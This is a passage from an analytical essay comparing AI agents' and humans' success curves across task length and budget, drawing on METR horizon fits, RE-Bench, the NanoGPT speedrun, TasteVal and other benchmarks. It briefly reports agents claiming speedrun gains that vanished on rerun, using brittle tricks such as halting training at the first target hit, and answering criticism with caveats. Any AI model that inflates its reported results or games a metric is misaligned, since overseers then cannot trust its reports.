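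That last result persuaded Ord to give up constant failure rates. A better fit alone would not have done so, because a Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential one, but κ was significantly below 1 for every AI model. Ord also noticed that the models' κ values cluster around 0.6 and have changed little over the years, while the scale of the curves has grown enormously. The curves of successive AI models are therefore roughly stretched copies of one another, which agrees with METR's finding that a common slope for all AI models predicts best. On these fits, a single rescaling describes progress from one AI model to the next fairly well, but it describes the difference between agents and people poorly.

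Even if an agent with κ = 0.6 and a person with κ = 0.37 have the same 50% horizon, c varies widely with reliability. Replacing each curve with the logistic curve that has the same slope at its midpoint tests how much this variation depends on the Weibull formula. Matching the slopes gives β = 2κ ln 2, which is 0.83 for the agent and 0.51 for the person.

| Success rate | Agent ÷ human horizon, Weibull | Agent ÷ human horizon, logistic |
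|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | 31 |
| 95% | 15 | 9 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.11 |

METR's logistic fits give a β of 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.55 for people, so the two formulas show a similar difference in steepness. They also imply similar values of c for success rates between 20% and 80%, so the choice between them hardly matters in that range.

The choice of formula matters a great deal at 99%. Ord notes that, for a single AI model, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. Hamilton estimates that telling the formulas apart at failure rates near one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks; METR had 170. The factor of 80 in the table therefore comes mostly from the formula. It is still safe to say that an agent that matches people at 50% has a larger advantage on short, routine tasks than its headline horizon suggests,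 and a disadvantage on long ones.

Hamilton warns that the two Weibull parameters are correlated and the data are limited, so the fits could easily reflect noise. This is a bigger problem for estimating the κ of any one model than for the general contrast between people and agents, because the human value lies below the whole range for leading models.

### Where the curves cross

At the crossing point, which *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses to measure progress, the two logistic curves give the same success rate, so

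β_A ln(h_A/t) = β_H ln(h_H/t),

and solving for t gives

t* = h_A × (h_A/h_H)^(β_H/(β_A − β_H)).

The slopes appear only as a ratio, so any unit works as long as it is the same for both. GPT-5's slope is 0.58 per doubling of task length, against 0.38 for people, and the curves cross at about 4.5 hours, almost twice GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. Both succeed about 36% of the time there. GPT-5 is more reliable than METR's contractors on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

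The essay argues that this comparison is fairer than METR's usual one, which measures how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls to 50%. People fail long tasks too. Extrapolating METR's human curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3%, so an agent that managed 50% would be far better than the people in METR's data. That is a good reason to compare agents with people at each length, but the crossing point is an unreliable way to do it. The difference between the slopes is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in the slopes can move the crossing point a lot.

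The problem became apparent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, and its fitted slope was 0.40 per doubling of task length, almost the same as the human slope. The table holds that horizon and the human curve fixed and varies only the model's slope.

| Model's slope per doubling | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| 0.58 | 38 hours |
| 0.50 | 6 days |
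| 0.45 | 10 weeks |
| 0.42 | 16 years |
| 0.40 | 460,000 years |

With unrounded slopes, the essay obtained a crossing point of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The crossing point for the previous model in the series, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 440 minutes. At 444 billion minutes, the fitted curves give both the model and a person about a one in 200,000 chance of success, so the curves cross where both would almost certainly fail. The essay warns against reading much into the figure.

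Uncertainty in the horizon also makes the crossing point uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for the original Opus 4.5 estimate. At the lower end of that range, with both slopes unchanged, the crossing point falls from hundreds of thousands of years to about 17 hours.

The essay also reports results for a stronger human baseline. In METR's fitted curve, people succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks, but better-paid people might well have managed 50%. Raising the human success rate on 16-hour tasks to 50%, while leaving the rate on one-minute tasks unchanged, cuts the crossing point for Opus 4.5 to 35.9 minutes. That is below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 minutes under the same baseline, whereas before the change Opus 4.5's crossing point was a billion times longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's.

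The crossing point also depends heavily on how better pay would change the human curve. The essay assumed that it would flatten the curve. If it instead stretched the whole curve sideways, giving people a 16-hour horizon with the same slope, the formula would put the crossing point for Opus 4.5 far below one second. People would then lead at every length in METR's suite, even though the model's own results had not changed. A crossing point is informative when the slopes are well apart, as with GPT-5, but when they are close it mostly reflects errors in the human data. A near match of slopes still favors a single rescaling, because one ratio then describes most of the comparison.

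### Newer models

A commenter on the essay suspected that the near match for Opus 4.5 was a fluke. The ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon is a simple measure of steepness, and a higher ratio means a flatter curve. The ratio was 5.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 4.4 for its o3, 5.2 for its GPT-5 and 5.4 for its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then rose to 10.6 for Opus 4.5. The essay's author replied that the slopes did approach the human one in a regression, but conceded that the trend was noisy. On a straight-line extrapolation, they would meet only around 2029.

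Hamilton's results also suggest a fluke. After METR released new data in early February 2026, Hamilton refitted the curves with Opus 4.5 included. The Weibull curves for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 now had scales similar to that of the human curve, but the human curve still had a lower κ. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a human-like κ, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon ordinary, and was puzzled when the fit gave it a κ like other agents'.

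Later refits make the puzzle smaller. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reanalysed both of METR's public datasets. For Opus 4.5, on the original tasks it had attempted at least twice, Zhao found a 50% horizon of 132 minutes and a β of 1.00, compared with METR's β of 0.58 (a slope of 0.40 per doubling). Against the same human curve, Zhao's figures put the crossing point at just over three hours. Zhao selected and weighted tasks differently from METR, and part of the gap may also come from a mistake in METR's regularisation, a penalty that discourages steep fitted slopes. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, according to the log on its results page, but the essay had used slopes from before the correction.

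Zhao's fits to the enlarged 228-task suite cover models up to early 2026. Combining them with METR's human curve (a 98-minute horizon and a β of 0.55) gives a value of c at each of three reliability levels.

| Model | 50% horizon | β | c at 80% | c at 50% | c at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 hours | 1.01 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 0.79 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 0.80 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
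| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | 0.69 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours | 0.61 | 8.6 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 hours | 0.67 | 16 | 10.5 | 6.8 |

These ratios are rough because the human curve comes from the smaller, original suite. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, c falls tenfold between 80% and 20% reliability, so a single value would be badly misleading. For Opus 4.6, it falls by only about a third. If the ratios are taken at face value, the three models with the longest horizons are approaching the human slope, and "about seven times the human horizon" would describe Opus 4.6 fairly well.

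There are good reasons to doubt the apparent convergence of AI slopes toward the human value. A few failures on easy tasks can flatten a fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) credited Opus 4.6 with success on every task under 15 minutes, and the model's horizons then implied a β above 0.9, well away from the human value. The apparent convergence therefore depends on a handful of failures on short tasks. Long tasks are also a problem, because a model with a horizon of 11 or 17 hours succeeds at many of the longest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could show its decline. If a common slope for all AI models is the best description, most of the variation in the β column is noise, and agents as a group still have steeper curves than people.

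New human data could settle this, but METR has added tasks faster than human attempts at them. The enlarged suite has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of them have measured human times, down from six. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in November 2026, and the longer tasks added then also came with estimated lengths. An estimated length is enough to place a task on an agent's curve, but not to show how often people would succeed at it. The update includes some direct comparisons with people, and Newsroom America reports that models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments, but a comparison on one kind of task gives a single gap, not how success changes with task length.

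### Why the curves have different shapes

Zhao mainly objects to Hamilton's explanation that human κ is low because people correct errors better than agents do. The points on the curve come from different tasks, so the curve cannot show how risk changes within a task.

In the extreme case, an agent would always solve some tasks and never solve others, with the solvable share shrinking as tasks get longer. Its success rate would fall smoothly with length even though chance played no part in any attempt, and a Weibull fit would still give a value for κ. Real agents partly fit this pattern. According to METR's results page, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, fails every time on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest.

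Zhao proves a general version of this point, assuming that the chance of failure on any one task follows a Weibull curve with shape k, and that some tasks are riskier than others, with the same spread of risk at every length. As tasks get longer, the risky ones drop out of the successes first, which flattens the pooled curve. The pooled shape κ therefore cannot exceed k, and any k at or above κ can produce exactly the same pooled curve. The results show only that k is at least 0.37 for people and at least 0.6 for agents. Both could have a k of 1, meaning a constant risk throughout each task, or people could have the higher k, which would reverse Hamilton's account.

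Repeated attempts at the same task supply some of the missing information. If risk is constant, attempting a one-hour task twice carries as much risk as attempting a two-hour task once, so the probability that both attempts succeed equals the agent's success rate at two hours. In general, the probability of two successes at length t equals the single-attempt success rate at length 2^(1/k) × t, which is four times t if k = 0.5 and 1.4 times t if k = 2. The more consistently an agent passes or fails the same tasks, the shorter this equivalent length is and the higher the implied k.

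METR's agents are very consistent across repeated runs of the same task. Zhao cites a finding by Fithian and a co-author that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of sets, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. In the original dataset, the implied k for the five leading models ranges from about 2.3 to 4.1, which would mean that risk rises during a task. The result is weaker in the enlarged dataset and disappears there when Zhao keeps only the tasks with measured human times. But no model shows clear evidence of falling risk in any version of the analysis. An anonymous paper that Zhao cites as concurrent work also found values of k above 1 and called the reported decline in risk an artefact of pooling.

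This evidence doesn't justify replacing "risk falls" with "risk rises". The calculation assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task, which Zhao's own experiments show can be false. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of 24 or 48 arithmetic steps in which the first 24 steps were the same. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps, got the shared steps right 31.5 percentage points less often in the longer chains. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. These are artificial puzzles, unlike METR's tasks, but they show that a longer task can be harder from its first step. Results that record only whether the whole task succeeded usually aren't enough to distinguish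 this added difficulty from risk that builds up along the way.

The problem is worse for people, because a person who repeats a task remembers the first attempt, and two contractors who try the same task differ in skill. METR's human data therefore can't provide a k to compare with the agents'. If risk were constant within every task for everyone, the human κ of 0.37, compared with 0.6 for agents, would mean that failure rates vary more among human attempts than among a single agent's attempts, which is plausible for such a mixed group of people.

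None of this removes the observed difference in shape, because length curves and a single rescaling are both defined by success rates across tasks. If the agent's curve is steeper than the human one, c varies with reliability, whatever the cause. The cause does affect whether the result will hold for other people and tasks. A difference produced by error correction should appear wherever long tasks give workers a chance to notice and repair mistakes. One produced by variety among METR's contractors, or by its selection of tasks, could shrink or reverse with a different group or set of tasks. The cause also affects what developers should do. Hamilton suggests training models so that their risk of failure falls as they work, as people's supposedly does, but METR's curves give no evidence that this explains the difference between agents and people.

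## Evidence from experiments that vary time or money

Testing the budget-curve claim, s_A(x) = s_H(kx), requires scores for people and agents on the same task at several budgets, which length curves don't provide. Experiments that record these scores are rare because each task needs experts for a day or more. In two of them, from 2024 and 2025, the curves crossed, which rules out a single rescaling. In one from October 2026, an agent was ahead of the experts, by an average factor that barely changed over most of the budget range.

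### Curves that cross

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, sets seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making code for a graphics processor run faster. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. According to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the top agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours per problem, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours. At eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead.

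No factor k fits both results, as long as extra time never lowers a person's score. With k at 1 or less, the agent could not lead at two hours, and with k above 1 it could not be behind at 32. The same reasoning covers any two curves that start from the same score and then swap places within the measured range. (If they start from different scores, a single rescaling fails at once, because multiplying a budget of zero by k still gives zero.)

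If no single factor relates the agent and human curves in hours, none relates them in dollars either, as long as each worker's hourly cost is constant, because converting hours to dollars only rescales each curve. If an hour of the agent's work costs a tenth as much as an hour of the expert's, the agent's curve moves left by a factor of ten relative to the human one, and the crossing may disappear from the chart. The agent could then be cheaper at every score anyone has measured, but the ratio between the two costs would still vary with the score.

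A more promising way to keep the assumption is to allow for the time people spend getting started. Suppose an expert needs six hours to read the material and then works at twice the agent's speed. The agent leads for the first 12 hours and the expert after that, even though their working speeds differ by a constant factor. Two numbers, a start-up time and a speed ratio, would then describe the whole comparison.

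*PaperBench* (2025) gives some support to this idea but also shows its limits. The benchmark asks agents and people to replicate published AI research from scratch. Its human participants had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning, and their scores rose slowly in the first hours, perhaps because they were digesting the paper. The researchers graded the work of OpenAI's o1 at 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours into its run. It was ahead at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. If the human curve were a stretched copy of o1's, human scores would also have levelled off at o1's level and stayed there until people had worked about 36 times as long as when the plateau began. Human scores rose past that level, so reading time can explain the slow human start but not why the agent stopped improving so early.

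Both studies used models that are now old, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 review, found no later results for this kind of test. More recent pass-or-fail results do show that agents have improved. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's public run logs, lists success rates on the seven problems of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6. The pass mark is the average human score after about eight hours, the budget at which the 2024 curves crossed. A pass rate at that one threshold can't show whether the Opus 4.6 curve would still cross the human one at a longer budget, such as 32 or 300 hours.

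### The NanoGPT study

In July 2026 METR tried to measure the crossing point in dollars, by estimating each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which it stops outperforming people. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

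METR had to estimate the human side of the comparison because nobody had logged the contributors' hours. It interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1% reduction. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, which came to 10 hours per 1%. The model's total for the six interview records was too low, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gave 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour this is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

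The true figure could easily be twice as large. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours of work, while the language model estimated 7. One contributor also mentioned about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion over the year, which the estimate leaves out. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours add about 28 to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average.

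METR then ran six models as agents, starting from the record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for model usage and computing. Because training times vary by chance, an agent that keeps its best result will collect lucky runs, so METR repeated every claimed improvement at least 40 times. In the repeated runs, all the progress reported by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. About 1% remained for GPT-5.5 and about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The expenditure horizons were zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and between $600 and $3,300 for the other four models.

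METR recalculated the horizons of the best two models under lower and higher assumed costs of human work. At the horizon, the agent and the people have made the same gain, so dividing the horizon by the assumed cost of a 1% gain gives the size of their shared gain in percent.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 horizon | Opus 4.8 gain | GPT-5.5 horizon | GPT-5.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
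| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. (The $14,400 is extrapolated beyond what METR spent, on the assumption that the agent would have made no further progress.) The expenditure horizon is therefore no more reliable as a headline number than the few recollections of working hours it is based on.

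The evidence against a single rescaling is much sturdier, because an error in the human cost multiplies every value of k by the same factor. At $2,500 per 1%, the gain Opus 4.8 had made after spending $120 would have cost $300 by hand, so k is 2.5. It falls to 1 after $3,300 and to 0.36 after $10,000, when the agent's 1.44% gain would have cost $3,600 by hand. If the human cost were $10,000 per 1%, all three values would be four times as large, and the first would still be about seven times the last.

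This depends on the human line being straight. METR assumed that each further 1% gain costs people the same, and the records support this over a far wider range than the agents covered, because the cost hardly changed while the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. But the line is an average over many people and many failed ideas, so one contributor with $3,300 to spend might well find nothing. The evidence on agents is also limited, with a single run per model and an early gain of 0.12% that is small compared with the noise.

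The agents' costs also include computing, while the human line covers only labour. Computing made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, because the agents had constant access to 32 processors and used them freely. The two human contributors had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing over all their records, which the human line leaves out. A cheaper set-up would move the agent's curve to the left but barely change the horizon. Opus 4.8 levels off at 1.44%, which people would achieve for $3,600, so its horizon can't exceed that amount however cheap its experiments become. The early values of k would rise a great deal, but the gap between early and late values would remain.

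The speedrun's maintainer considered about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and about half of GPT-5.5's good enough to accept. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as stopping the training run as soon as it first reached the target. Counting only the acceptable gains lowers Opus 4.8's ceiling from about 1.5% to 0.9%. Earlier agents had also contributed to the starting program for these runs. Under the apple-picking model, this would have left less for a new agent to find.

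### An agent in front

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 experts on eight research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. To measure skill at designing experiments, it had the experts and models write no code and instead describe their experiments to the same coding agent, which ran them on one Nvidia H100 processor for up to 40 hours. The horizontal axis is therefore processor time, not wages or tokens. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

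Each run contributes to that figure at only one score. Jaffe and Sherburn take whichever final score is lower, the expert's or the model's, and look up when the other first reached it. For example, if the expert's final score is lower and the model reached it in 20 hours against the expert's 40, the factor is 2. The figure therefore does not directly measure the factor at easier targets.

They also recalculated the results with all the runs cut short at various points between 5 and 40 hours, which comes close to testing for a single rescaling. If a model leads at a cut-off of B hours, x_A is the time it needed to reach the expert's score at B, and B/x_A is the value of k at that score. Repeating this for different cut-offs traces k along the human curve. For Opus 5.5, k stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 from 10 hours onwards. No other experiment comes as close to showing that one factor relates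 an agent's budget curve to the human one.

The factor is stable as an average over tasks. On individual tasks the factors often differ by orders of magnitude, so 2.3 is not a reliable estimate for a particular task, and a rise on one task could cancel a fall on another in the average.

Jaffe and Sherburn's method is also partly circular, because one step assumes a single rescaling. They compare recent models with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result into human units using a ratio between Opus 5.0 and the experts that they treat "as constant across score levels".

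We also can't tell from the data whether k is still 2.3 above the experts' best scores. Opus 5.5 finished about 14% higher than the experts on average, and checking k at that level would require letting the experts continue to about 92 processor hours.

A comparison between two versions of Claude suggests that the factor might not stay constant. If one curve were a stretched copy of the other, the more efficient model would also finish higher. Opus 5.0, in a set-up that made it think longer between experiments, was slightly less efficient than Opus 5.5 (2.11 against 2.30) but finished higher (29% above the experts against 14%). The uncertainties overlap, so this is weak evidence.

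An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including wages and computing. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot score against spending, Opus 5.5 scored higher for less money throughout, so it has no finite expenditure horizon. They saw no clear sign that a larger processor budget would put the experts ahead. A single rescaling would produce this pattern, but so would an agent curve that lies to the left of the human curve by a distance that varies with score.

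The tasks suit agents because every attempt gets a quick and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who could see their scores. The drop is not statistically significant with only four tasks, but because the factor may halve without this feedback, it is a poor guide to ordinary research.

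### How budget curves differ between agents

Studies without human participants can't estimate the rescaling factor k, but they can show whether budget curves keep the same shape from model to model. Length curves have roughly the same shape across models, since METR's best fit gives every AI model the same slope, but budget curves look much less alike.

McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token limits ten to a thousand times the usual ones on the five benchmarks they ran themselves. Newer models gained most at the large budgets. If the models' curves were stretched copies of a single curve that levels off, the newer model would instead be far ahead on small budgets, and the older one would close the gap as both approached the same ceiling.

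The experimental set-up also affects the curve's shape. In one version, the models could submit up to 999 answers and learned after each one whether it was right. This mattered most on a set of difficult academic questions and on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair. Comparing those curves with curves for people who submit only one answer would partly measure the value of the feedback.

The AI Security Institute, where most of that work took place, has also studied how a larger token budget affects the length of tasks agents can do. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon on short hacking exercises from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the newest models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one slightly older model. Horizons therefore grew six- or sevenfold with twenty times the tokens. They would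 have grown twentyfold if success depended only on budget divided by task length, and 2.7-fold at the low rate of return that Greenblatt expects on easily checked work.

On these figures, doubling the length of a task roughly triples an agent's token bill, while a person's wages double. So the agent's cost advantage shrinks as tasks get longer, though fairly slowly. The horizons seem to come from cutting long runs short, so Greenblatt's objection to METR's early data may apply here too. If so, the horizons may have grown less than sixfold, and the agent's advantage may shrink faster. On the other hand, AISI found that the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task used them roughly in proportion to human time, or somewhat less. The extra cost on long tasks therefore comes from requiring the agent to succeed four times out of five.

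The performance curves of two AI models can cross, just as those of a model and a person can. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 26 engineering tasks, from designing an aircraft to speeding up a database, with time limits from 1/128 of the full allowance to all of it. The full allowance was between 4 and 18 hours. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth, the two were level at a quarter, and Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full limit. By the argument used for RE-Bench, no single factor relates these two models' curves.

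For the two GPT models, each doubling of the time limit added about 5 points. For the two Claude models, the gain per doubling grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. The Astra and Fable 5.2 curves no longer cross when plotted against tokens instead of hours, because Astra scores higher at every token count it reaches and Fable 5.2 surpasses it only by using more tokens. The curves still differ in shape, as they would after any conversion of units at a constant rate.

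A single agent's performance curve can also differ between subjects. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write training tasks of a suitable difficulty for another AI model. When Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 because it had time to test its drafts on the other model and adjust them. The three subjects gained unequally, and the one with the highest score at 45 minutes no longer ranked first at 180.

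A performance curve can stop rising for several reasons. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five recent AI papers, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked an agent running GPT-5 to come up with something as good. The agent's performance levelled off after about nine hours, and it beat the older methods supplied with the code in only one run out of 15. The plateau could be a true ceiling, but Garikaparthi and colleagues also blame impatience, poor time management and the limited length of text the model can take in. Some tasks also had a spending limit of about $10, and a run that used up its budget after nine hours would show the same plateau. The original papers give a final human score for each problem but don't record how it grew, so the agent's plateau can't be compared with a human curve.

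### The budget a worker expects

Cole and colleagues also showed that an agent's score depends on how much time it is told it has. When they told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for a task instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points on aircraft design and by 7.1 points on forecasting storm surges, even though about four fifths of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Opus planned less work when it was told it had four hours, and none of those runs reached the limit.

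The same agent therefore has two budget curves, depending on how it is measured. Cutting the eight-hour runs off at four hours gives a curve that is almost flat between four and eight hours, because most of the work was already complete. Comparing runs that expected four hours with runs that expected eight gives a curve that climbs steeply over that interval. Contrary to Greenblatt's worry, cutting runs short here would make the agent look too strong on a small budget. The size of the effect also varies by model. GLM-5.3 worked for the same time and scored the same on the aircraft task whether it expected eight hours or sixteen.

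People pace themselves too. RE-Bench and TasteVal each gave all their experts the same time limit, so the human scores at shorter times come from people who were planning to use the full limit. Someone with only one hour to replicate a paper would presumably skim it and start work. The lead that agents held early in a task in 2024 and 2025 may therefore be partly due to experts still reading because they had time to. Measuring how much would require giving separate groups of people different time limits.

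Some agents leave most of a large budget unspent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. Both runs ended with hours left and less than half the money spent, although the instructions encouraged the agents to use the rest. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

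An agent that stops before spending its budget appears to have hit a ceiling if its performance is plotted against the money on offer, whereas its curve ends early if plotted against the money it spent. To avoid this problem, METR's software for the NanoGPT runs prompted agents to continue when they declared themselves finished, and TasteVal did not let them stop before the budget ran out. Those curves therefore describe agents under a kind of supervision, and an employer who leaves an agent alone may get less. Working longer might not have fixed the two papers, because Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and answered criticism by adding caveats.

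### The best of several attempts

Each 32-hour score in RE-Bench is the best result from several shorter attempts that add up to 32 hours. For people, that means the best of four eight-hour attempts. Some agents did best with many half-hour attempts and others with fewer two-hour ones. One expert working for 32 hours might have done much better than the best of four experts working for eight hours each, and the same could be true of an agent.

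Cole and colleagues tested this directly on agents. On five tasks, they compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, submitting whichever of the two looked better on the examples available to the agent. The long run scored 5.7 points higher. It would still have scored 3.4 points higher if the better short run had always been submitted. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over separate attempts works best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks where an agent builds something step by step. For engineering and research, curves made from repeated short attempts will therefore usually be too low at large budgets.

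TasteVal has a different imbalance, because its human curve uses the best attempt on each task, from an average of three, while a model's figure averages six runs. The calculation counts only 40 hours of expert time, the length of one attempt, though finding the best of three took about 120. A comparison with a typical expert would put Opus 5.5 further ahead.

Repetition can even manufacture a single rescaling. Suppose that each attempt at a task costs c and succeeds with probability p, that attempts are independent, and that someone can recognise a success. After spending x, the chance of at least one success is

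1 − (1 − p)^(x/c) = 1 − exp(−rx), where r = −ln(1 − p)/c.

Independent retries produce the apple model's curve with every apple within reach, so any two workers who only retry differ by a single rescaling. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time at $10 an attempt and a person succeeds 70% of the time at $500, the person needs 9.3 times as much money as the agent to reach any given reliability (k = 9.3). This match comes from the retrying, so we can't infer from it how either one works. It also requires that the outcome of each attempt not depend on the others. METR's agents mostly pass or fail the same task every time, so a real agent's curve would rise quickly and then level off.

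### Shared costs

Human and agent researchers both have to pay for experiments, and cheap labour doesn't lower that cost. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed, 40 hours of processor time cost $100, which is about 1% of the total cost of an expert's run in TasteVal and more than a third of the total for a run with Opus 5.5.

If experiments make up a larger share of the cost at higher scores, the ratio of the agent's cost to the expert's will rise with the target score, even when a single rescaling holds exactly for labour. Suppose a modest improvement takes $1,000 of an expert's time and $100 of computing for experiments, and an agent does the expert's part for $30. The total is $130 with the agent and $1,100 with the expert, a ratio of 0.12. If a larger improvement takes $2,000 of the expert's time and $2,000 of computing, and the agent does the expert's part for $60, the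 totals are $2,060 and $4,000. The ratio rises to 0.52, although the agent's labour still costs 3% as much as the expert's.

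## Evidence from comparing tasks one by one

In TasteVal, the agent's average advantage barely changed with the budget, yet its advantage on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. A stricter version of the single-rescaling assumption applies the factor to every task separately. If x_H(i) and x_A(i) are the least that a person and an agent must spend to complete task i, then for one constant k and every i,

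x_A(i) = x_H(i)/k.

Dividing a list of numbers by a constant leaves their order unchanged, so under this version tasks must rank in the same order of difficulty for people and agents. A matching order doesn't show that the costs differ by a constant factor, however. If three tasks cost a person $100, $200 and $400 and an agent $1, $100 and $300, the order matches, but the agent's cost rises from 1% to 75% of the person's. Order is still easier to check than cost, because researchers can rank tasks by failure rates, times or ratings without finding a common unit for people and agents.

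### How an average hides the order

Suppose a benchmark has four tasks, and each worker completes a task once the budget covers its cost.

| Task | Person's cost | Agent's cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $80 | 0.8 |
| B | $200 | $10 | 0.05 |
| C | $400 | $40 | 0.1 |
| D | $800 | $20 | 0.025 |

The person completes a quarter of the benchmark with $100 per task, half with $200, three quarters with $400 and all of it with $800. The agent reaches the same scores with $10, $20, $40 and $80. The budget curves therefore differ by a single rescaling with k = 10, and no one could find a problem with that rescaling by analyzing only the overall scores.

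The cost ratios for individual tasks differ by up to a factor of 32. The orders of difficulty for agents and humans are closer to reversed than to identical, with a rank correlation of −0.4 on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). A firm that needs all four tasks pays a tenth of the human price, as the curves imply, but a firm that needs only tasks like A saves 20%.

A length curve is more likely to reveal that tasks rank differently for agents and people, because its horizontal axis orders the tasks by how long they take people. Given $30 per task, the agent completes B and D but not A and C, so its success doesn't fall as the tasks get longer for people. Tasks that rank differently for agents flatten the agent's length curve, so a very shallow slope suggests that the two orders disagree.

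### Differences between domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared slopes across many kinds of work. It used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many AI models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. For benchmarks with scores for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR fitted a horizon and a slope for each model, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The other benchmarks had only an overall score, which can't determine both parameters, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the average on its own suite, and solved for the horizon.

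METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling. At that slope, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%. This rule excluded Video-MME, a set of questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so its extrapolated 50% horizon was over 1,000 minutes. This result is weaker evidence about human difficulty than it seems, because METR used the length of the video as the task length, and a person can skip through a long video in much less time. On CG-Bench, a similar benchmark that marks the relevant segments, METR found that even the length of those segments had little or no effect on the success of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

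The benchmarks that passed have different slopes. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, success falls much faster with length than on METR's own tasks. The lengths are one METR researcher's rough practice times, 8 minutes for an easy puzzle and 40 for a hard one, but METR calculates that the slopes would match only if hard puzzles took about 40 times as long as easy ones, rather than five times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the slope depends on the model. The older GPT-4 Turbo did worse on questions that take experts longer, while length made little difference to the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the data are noisy. Length may also predict success better than pay does. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant link between what a job paid and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

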